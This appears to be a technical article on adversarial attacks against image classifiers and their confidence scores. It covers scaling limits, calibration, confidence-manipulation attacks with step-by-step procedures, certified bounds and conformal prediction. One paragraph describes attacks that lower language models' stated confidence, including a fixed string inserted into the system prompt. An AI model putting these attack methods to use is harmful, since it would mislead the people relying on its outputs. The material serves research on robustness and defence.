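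Most of the loss comes from the last term, which neither a larger network nor more images can reduce. With unlimited network size and unlimited images from the same generator, the formula gives about 84%. A perfect generator would lower E to 0.48 and raise the limit to 90%. Progress towards either figure is slow, because halving the first term takes 18 times as many weights and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That is roughly 700 million times the computation their best network needed.

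The formula is more reliable for planning the next experiment than for estimating the limit. It correctly indicated that the 2023 record holder was too large for its training data. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of that size scored 71.59%, about a point higher. The 90% ceiling, however, is extrapolated to a loss well below any that the networks reached. The straight line relating loss to accuracy can't hold down to zero loss, where it gives 126% accuracy. A second formula that fitted the results about as well has an E of 0.52 for perfect images, which puts the ceiling at 87%. Both formulas describe only one family of networks and one training method.

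### Images that no longer fit their label

The limit could also come from the test. RobustBench counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label of the original photograph, which assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what the picture shows. To check this assumption, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the clean versions.

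On average, the people were about 25 points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had changed what the image appeared to show, for example by making a horse look like a dog. The rest no longer showed a clear object.

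Assuming people would have classified all the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure, which is close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

The agreement may be partly luck. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people also misread some of the clean versions, so the attack accounts for only about two thirds of their errors. The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. There were only three raters, all from the team whose hypothesis they were testing. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because AutoAttack optimized the images to fool the network. An attacker who could compute gradients through a person's visual system would presumably fool people more often.

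Other experiments support the basic finding. As Bartoldson and colleagues recount, Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that perturbations made for ordinary networks could mislead people who saw the images only briefly, though generally not people who had time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that subtle manipulations influence both human and machine perception. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) fooled people on detailed ImageNet pictures with small L2 perturbations, more easily when the network they attacked had first been made robust.

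That last result explains why the problem appeared only recently. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with a pattern that means nothing to a person. As networks become more robust, such patterns stop working, and the attack has to change features that people also look at. A person can still name the object in most images perturbed by 8/255, but not in some of those made to attack the best networks.

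### Where the record stands

In April 2026 the 2024 network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 73.71%, and Wang, Pang and colleagues' 2023 network still led the CIFAR-100 one at 42.66%. Later papers that test with AutoAttack don't appear to have beaten the CIFAR-10 figure. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) lists a 2024 method at 73.05%, but that method cleans up the input before classifying it, and AutoAttack is a less reliable test of such defences. Much recent work has a different aim. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, looks for components that improve smaller networks, and starts from a baseline of 48.18%.

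The April copy of the leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024, so the plateau may be partly due to a lack of attempts. That would not be surprising, given how much compute the scaling law predicts for another few points of robust accuracy.

The benchmark's definition of an error explains the smaller part of the remaining gap. Of the best network's 2,629 failures, 727, or a little over a quarter, are on invalid images. Even that share is probably too high, because an attack that had to keep the object recognisable might have found another perturbation of the same photograph that fooled the network. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, the network's score rose only to 79.49%.

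In the other 1,902 images, at least some of the raters could still see the right object, so the network fails to use information that is there. By the fitted formula, more data and computation would help only very slowly, and better generators would add only a few points. The main obstacle on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to be the training method, which needs hundreds of millions of images to learn ten classes and still misses objects that people can see. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem does not show that so much data is unavoidable, because the theorem depends on the distribution of the images, and their second model needed no extra examples once the classifier had the right first step. Nobody has found an equivalent of that step for photographs. It is too early to speak of a plateau on ImageNet, because results were still improving with scale in the largest training run so far.

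## 2014 to now: what perturbations do to confidence

The most robust CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. Those errors would do less harm if the network reported low confidence whenever it was wrong, because users could then set those answers aside. Many networks nearly do this on ordinary images, but an attacker can control the reported confidence as well as the label.

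### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. To measure this, researchers sort test images into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence Pₖ in each bin with the accuracy Aₖ. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images nₖ in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |Aₖ − Pₖ|

Suppose a network classifies 100 images. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 95% and gets 54 right, and it gives the other 40 a confidence of 70% and gets 32 right. The first bin is overconfident by 5 points and the second underconfident by 10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. These errors mostly cancel in the overall averages, where the mean confidence is 85% and the accuracy is 86%.

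Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer classification errors. They linked the change to greater model capacity and to newer methods of normalisation and regularisation. Their simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the best. It divides all the logits by one constant T, chosen on held-out images. With T = 2, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 87% to 67%. The scaling doesn't affect accuracy because the predicted class stays the same.

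*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that the link between model size and poor calibration was weaker than in earlier architectures.

Calibration is measured as an average over images drawn from one distribution, so good calibration on test images doesn't guarantee good calibration on inputs an attacker has chosen. The undefended WideResNet on RobustBench misclassifies every attacked image, so any confidence it reports under attack is too high, even if it is perfectly calibrated on ordinary images. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because dividing the logits by a constant chosen on ordinary images still leaves the wrong class with the highest score.

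### Confident answers to meaningless images

In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune looked for images that contain no recognisable object but still get a confident label. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a population of images and kept the ones that raised the network's confidence in some class. The results looked like static or abstract patterns to people. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet assigned some of them to a class with 99.99% confidence.

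Softmax has no way to express "none of these", but it could still spread the probability evenly, with 10% for each of ten classes. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a ReLU network does the opposite far from the data. The argument has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and it is exactly linear within each.
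2. A straight line that starts at the origin and never ends can cross only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance it stays in one of them.
3. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate with the distance t, so the logit for class k is sₖt + cₖ.
4. Unless two classes tie for the largest rate, the lead of the top class grows without limit, and softmax pushes its probability towards 1.

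Ties occur only in exceptional directions, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region. If two classes have logits of 0.4t + 1 and 0.1t + 2 in the last region, the first leads by 0.3t − 1, which gives it a probability of 62% at t = 5, 88% at t = 10, 99.3% at t = 20 and 99.9999% at t = 50. This is true whether or not any training image lies in that direction. Dividing the logits by a constant greater than 1 only means that the same confidence is reached at a larger t.

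The theorem may not explain Nguyen and colleagues' images, because pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1 and the last region may begin well outside that range. It does show that a ReLU network does not automatically become unsure when an input is unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues therefore trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, including versions perturbed to raise the confidence.

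Methods built to measure uncertainty can fail on unfamiliar images too. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) perturbed images from outside the classes the networks had learned. In its examples, an ensemble of adversarially trained networks assigned a perturbed picture of a house number to a known class with more than 90% confidence, and so did a separate uncertainty method called DUE. Larger perturbations didn't always strengthen the attack, and on house numbers they made an ordinary ensemble reject more images.

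### Why a confidence threshold is a weak filter

A user might reject every answer with a confidence below 90%. This works against an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, because the image then lies just past the decision boundary, where the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. An attacker with some perturbation budget left can keep changing the image to raise the wrong class's confidence above the threshold.

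A small perturbation can be enough to make a classifier confidently wrong. In the hypothetical linear classifier for CIFAR-10, an aligned perturbation of 8/255 moves the logit by 4.8. If an image starts with a logit of 1 in favour of the correct class, about a fifth of that perturbation brings it to the decision boundary. The rest carries the logit to −3.8, where the wrong class has a confidence of 97.8%. On real networks, the single-step attacks of 2014 already produced wrong answers with an average confidence above 96% on two of the three tested.

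A confidence threshold forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation, which may matter on a network that already resists small ones. But it has to be tested against an attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class. Published detectors often failed because their designers had not tested them against attacks built to evade them.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also leave every label alone. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked systems that answer only when their confidence is high and pass the remaining images to a person. Such a system depends on the order of the confidence scores, with right answers mostly above wrong ones. The attack reverses that order:

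1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted label with respect to the image.
2. If the label is right, take one step that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take one that raises it.
3. If the step changes the label, halve it and try again, up to 15 times.

The perturbations can be very small because no image has to cross the decision boundary. On EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet classifier, a white-box attack with an L-infinity bound of 0.005 (about 1.3/255) left accuracy at 77.67%, but under the attack almost all of the most confident 20% of the network's answers were wrong.

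The table gives the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible threshold, for ImageNet networks at the same budget. In the black-box attacks, Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradients on other networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures the uncertainty of the averaged output.

| Source of the confidence score | Attack | Before | After |
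|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, EfficientNet-B0 | White-box | 6.9% | 55.3% |
| Softmax, EfficientNet-B0 | Black-box | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| Softmax, ResNet-50 | Black-box | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | Black-box | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, VGG-16 | Black-box | 8.6% | 18.9% |

The attack was much stronger on ResNet-50 than on EfficientNet-B0 in the black-box setting, probably because the substitute networks were also ResNet-50s. Ensembles resisted the attack better than single networks, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones, but none was safe. Bayesian models, which average over many possible settings of the weights, are not inherently robust either. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, point out that an attacker can target the whole distribution of such a model's predictions.

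Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns a separate score to decide which images to accept. On CIFAR-10, a version built on ResNet-18 misclassified 0.12% of the images it accepted, which made up 64.8% of the test set. The attack raised this error rate to 7.96%. The network misclassifies 5.17% of all test images, so if all of those were among the accepted images, the rate would be 5.17/64.8, or 7.98%. The attack therefore caused the network to accept practically all of the images it misclassified.

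The same calculation shows the limit of such attacks. They create no new errors, so if a classifier makes few errors, few can get through the filter. The attacker also has to know which answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to find them, or raising confidence only in the answers the attacker wants, such as loan approvals. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system needs even less knowledge. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a medical system that uses its uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge could raise the uncertainty for every patient.

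### How badly calibrated a network can become

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, extended this idea to four attacks, all of which keep the predicted label:

- an underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the top class and the runner-up;
- an overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 1;
- a maximum miscalibration attack makes right answers underconfident and wrong ones overconfident;
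- a random confidence attack picks a target confidence by chance for each image, which does less damage but leaves more plausible scores.

White-box attacks built on PGD and black-box attacks built on Square Attack badly distorted the confidence scores of a ResNet and a vision transformer on images of everyday objects and traffic signs. The black-box attacks needed few queries.

They also proved how large the calibration error can become. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. In the worst case, the wrong answers, a share of 1 − q, all have 100% confidence, and each has a gap of 1. The right answers have the lowest possible top probability, 1/K, and a gap of 1 − 1/K. The total is

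(1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

For a network with 80% accuracy on 100 classes, the calibration error could reach 99.2% if an attack minimized confidence in the right answers and maximized it in the wrong ones. An overconfidence attack alone could raise the error only to 20%, since 80% of the answers would still be right. Most of the possible damage to accurate networks therefore comes from lost confidence in right answers, which makes people check work they could have trusted.

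None of the defences that Obadinma and colleagues tried, including adversarial training on their own attacks, fully solved the problem. Another of these defences, compression scaling, maps low confidence scores to higher ones, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. This undoes some of the damage from underconfidence attacks, but it also makes the network more confident in its mistakes.

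The underconfidence attack stops lowering confidence once the top two classes are equally likely, which can leave each at nearly 50%, far from the worst case of 1/K for K classes. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the attack's objective with one that pulls all the probabilities towards equality. Their targets are graph neural networks, which classify items such as bank accounts by their connections, and the attacker adds or removes connections instead of changing pixels. In their example, a fraudster lowers the system's confidence in a correct "fraud" label from 99% to 60%, too low for automatic action. They also prove that networks with higher accuracy or more classes are more vulnerable. For example, if every confidence falls to 1/K while accuracy stays at q, the calibration error is q − 1/K, which rises with both q and K.

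### CLIP and language models

Attacks aimed only at the label can also distort confidence. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on 16 image datasets with PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, AutoAttack lowered CLIP's average accuracy from 64.45% to 0.51%. On most of the datasets, all three attacks also lowered the model's uncertainty, which should rise when a model starts to fail. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the output probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one has all the probability. Uncertainty may fall because the attack searches for an image that strongly matches the wrong description, which can be an easier case for the network than an ambiguous photograph.

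Their repair retrains the image encoder on perturbed images. Besides the usual loss, it penalises differences between the clean and perturbed outputs in the relative scores of the classes and in the overall strength of the match, which softmax discards. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 30.58%, and clean accuracy fell to 54.17%. The best earlier method in their comparison had almost the same accuracy under attack, 30.52%, but only 49.91% on clean images. In a further test at 2/255, the repaired network had a lower calibration error than the other defended versions. All of these attacks tried to change the predicted label, so the results don't show how well the repaired network's uncertainty estimates would withstand an attack aimed directly at them.

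Language models can also state their confidence in words, such as "80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower this stated confidence in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. One of their attacks replaces, swaps or removes words in a question. Averaged over Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on three sets of questions, it lowered stated confidence by 7.6 percentage points and changed 42% of the answers that were initially correct. Part of this effect may be legitimate, because removing a word can change what a question means. Another attack adds a fixed string of words to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, so it affects every later question. The largest reduction in average confidence from any attack was about 30%, and most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. They also tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but all four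 models are several generations old, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

### Adversarial training makes networks underconfident

Adversarial training lowers confidence on ordinary images, often too far. In 2021, *RobustBench* measured the calibration of the CIFAR-10 networks in its collection. The networks trained for L-infinity robustness had an average expected calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for the ordinary network, and one reached 70%. Nearly all of the robust networks were underconfident. If a network is 87% accurate and underconfident throughout by 21 points, its average confidence is 66%.

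The likely reason is that an adversarially trained network gets many of its perturbed training images wrong, and being less confident on those images lowers the loss. Training also forces the network's output to change little between a clean image and its perturbed versions, so its confidence falls on clean images too.

On ordinary images, this is easy to correct by dividing the logits by a temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities. For example, T = 0.5 turns logits of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 back into 5, 3 and 1. Rescaling reduced the robust networks' calibration errors to nearly the level of the ordinary network's, though most of the remaining differences favoured the ordinary network. Without rescaling, networks trained for L2 robustness were sometimes better calibrated than the ordinary network, but rescaling both removed this advantage.

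A single temperature can't correct the network's confidence on both clean and attacked images. Suppose a network with 87% accuracy on clean images and 44% under attack reports an average confidence of 66% in both cases. It is underconfident by 21 points on clean images and overconfident by 22 under attack. Lowering the temperature until confidence matches the clean accuracy would roughly double the overconfidence under attack. The right correction depends on whether the image has been perturbed, which the network can't reliably detect.

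Low confidence doesn't help much with unfamiliar images either. RobustBench used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, textures and the objects in CIFAR-100. Networks made robust to L-infinity perturbations separated them less well than ordinary networks, and networks made robust to L2 perturbations did about as well as ordinary ones.

It is less clear whether adversarial training protects against attacks on confidence alone. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an adversarially trained network and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* examined a range of RobustBench networks and concluded instead that resistance to ordinary adversarial examples also makes uncertainty harder to manipulate. There is good reason to expect some protection, because TRADES and similar methods penalise changes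 in the output probabilities. But an attack on confidence can partly succeed even when these probabilities change only a little, because small changes can leave the network more confident in some of its wrong answers than in some of its right ones.

### Training for low confidence under attack

In 2020, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains a network to give low confidence on heavily perturbed images rather than to classify them correctly. The system then rejects any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. For an unperturbed image, the training target is full confidence in the true class. As the perturbation grows, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes, which it reaches at the maximum perturbation size allowed in training. The attack used in training searches for the perturbation that gives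 the highest confidence in any wrong class.

The aim is to defend against more kinds of attack than ordinary adversarial training does. A network that learns to lose confidence as inputs move away from the training images may continue to do so beyond the L-infinity limit used in training and in other norms. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to keep the right label within 8/255, but doesn't train it to do so for larger perturbations.

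The method has no formal guarantee at any perturbation size. It also makes it easier for an attacker to get the system to reject a photograph it would have classified correctly, because the network learns to lose confidence in response to small perturbations. Whether this matters depends on what happens to rejected images, since a photo library can leave a picture unlabelled but a car has to interpret the road.

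### Certified confidence

Randomized smoothing can bound the confidence itself. Let s(x) be a network's average softmax probability for some class over noisy copies of an image x, with Gaussian noise of scale σ. The argument behind the smoothing theorem works for averages as well as for votes, and gives

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) ≤ s(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s(x)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

If a network's average confidence in a class is 90% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, no perturbation with an L2 length of up to 0.25 can take that average below about 78% or above about 96%.

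Aounon Kumar and colleagues tightened this bound in 2020 by using the whole distribution of the scores instead of just their average. If every noisy copy scores 90%, a perturbation has no low scores to make more common, so the average can't fall below 90%, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. If nine copies in ten score 100% and the rest score zero, the average is also 90%, but a perturbation could make the zeros much more common, and the best possible floor is still 78%.

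The resulting guarantee covers any L2 perturbation up to a chosen length, but it applies to the smoothed average, one of three quantities people may call a classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier labels 99 of 100 noisy copies of a picture "frog", with an average softmax probability of 70%. That 70% is the softmax confidence, and the vote share, from which Cohen and colleagues compute their certified radius, is 99%. The third quantity is the probability that the picture shows a frog. Estimating it requires checking how often the classifier was right on labelled pictures with similar scores, and the estimate holds only for pictures collected in the same way.

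### Certified calibration

A certificate for calibration has to connect confidence to how often the network is right. Suppose a network has a smoothed confidence of 90% on every test image and 90% of its predicted labels are correct. Suppose also that the smoothing theorem guarantees that no perturbation within an L2 radius of 0.25 changes any of these labels. Accuracy then stays at 90%, while confidence, with σ = 0.5, stays between 78% and 96%. The worst attack lowers the confidence of every correct prediction to 78% and raises that of every wrong one to 96%. The two groups then fall in different bins, with gaps between confidence and accuracy of 22 and 96 points, so the calibration error is 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 96, or about 29 points.

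Real test sets are harder to analyze because the images start with many different confidences, and an attack can move them between bins in many combinations. In 2023, Cornelius Emde and colleagues combined certified confidence ranges for individual images into bounds on the worst calibration error for the whole set. Each bound covers L2 perturbations within the certified radius and applies to a particular test set, not to a single answer. The method also has the drawbacks of smoothing.

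Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to avoid those costs with a method that works on any trained classifier. For each confidence bin, they bound the calibration error under perturbations of L2 length up to R by

calibration error on clean images + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L × R

Here m is the number of images in the bin, L is the steepest gradient of the confidence at any of those images, and the middle term allows for sampling error with α set to 0.05. With 200 images, a clean error of 3 points, L = 2 and R = 0.1, the terms are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.20, which add up to a bound of 33 points on the calibration error.

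The bound was tested on 11 sets of medical images at R = 0.1, a fifth of the standard L2 budget for CIFAR-10. On the eight sets where the test images resembled the calibration images, the measured error under attack stayed below the bound in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers. But the bounds were loose, typically 30 to 50 points from the measured error. The bound failed much more often on the other three sets, where the test images differed from the calibration images.

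Despite the name, this isn't a certificate in the same sense as the smoothing theorem, because the gradient gives the slope only at the image itself, and the confidence may change faster a short distance away. The middle term also doesn't cover a drop in accuracy caused by the attack, only chance variation in the sample. This omission is harmless as long as the original class keeps more than half of the probability, but below that the label can change. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as exploratory, and note that a network can stay well calibrated while misclassifying the perturbed images.

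### Sets of labels instead of a confidence

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. For a 90% rate, the method can use, for example, 999 held-out images, scoring each as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to its true class. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold, and the set for a new image includes every class whose score is at or below that threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it falls within the first 900 at least 90% of the time. The rate holds even if the network is badly calibrated or poor at its task, though the sets will then be large.

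An attack breaks the assumption that the new image resembles the held-out ones. Asaf Gendler and colleagues restored the guarantee in 2022 by smoothing each class's score, averaging it over noisy copies of the image and applying Φ⁻¹ to the average. By the same bound as for certified confidence, a perturbation of L2 length r can change the smoothed score by at most r/σ, so raising the threshold by r/σ keeps the true class in the set at least as often as before.

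Suppose the threshold is 0.5 after this transformation, so the set includes every class with an average probability of at least 31%. With σ = 0.25 and an L2 budget of 0.125, the threshold rises to 1.0, and the set includes every class with an average probability of at least 16%. Making the sets robust therefore makes them larger, on clean images as well as attacked ones.

The original guarantee assumed exact averages over the noise, but the method has to estimate them from a sample. Ge Yan, Yaniv Romano and Tsui-Wei Weng pointed out this flaw in 2024 and added an allowance for the sampling error. With this correction alone, the sets could grow to include every class, making them valid but useless, so they also changed how the method computes and scales the scores to keep the sets usably small.

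The 90% rate is an average over images, so it can be much lower for some classes or kinds of picture. The guarantee covers an attacker who perturbs each image within the L2 budget, but not one who chooses which images the system receives. Such an attacker can push the rate well below 90% without changing any pixels, by submitting only photographs that the network tends to misclassify.
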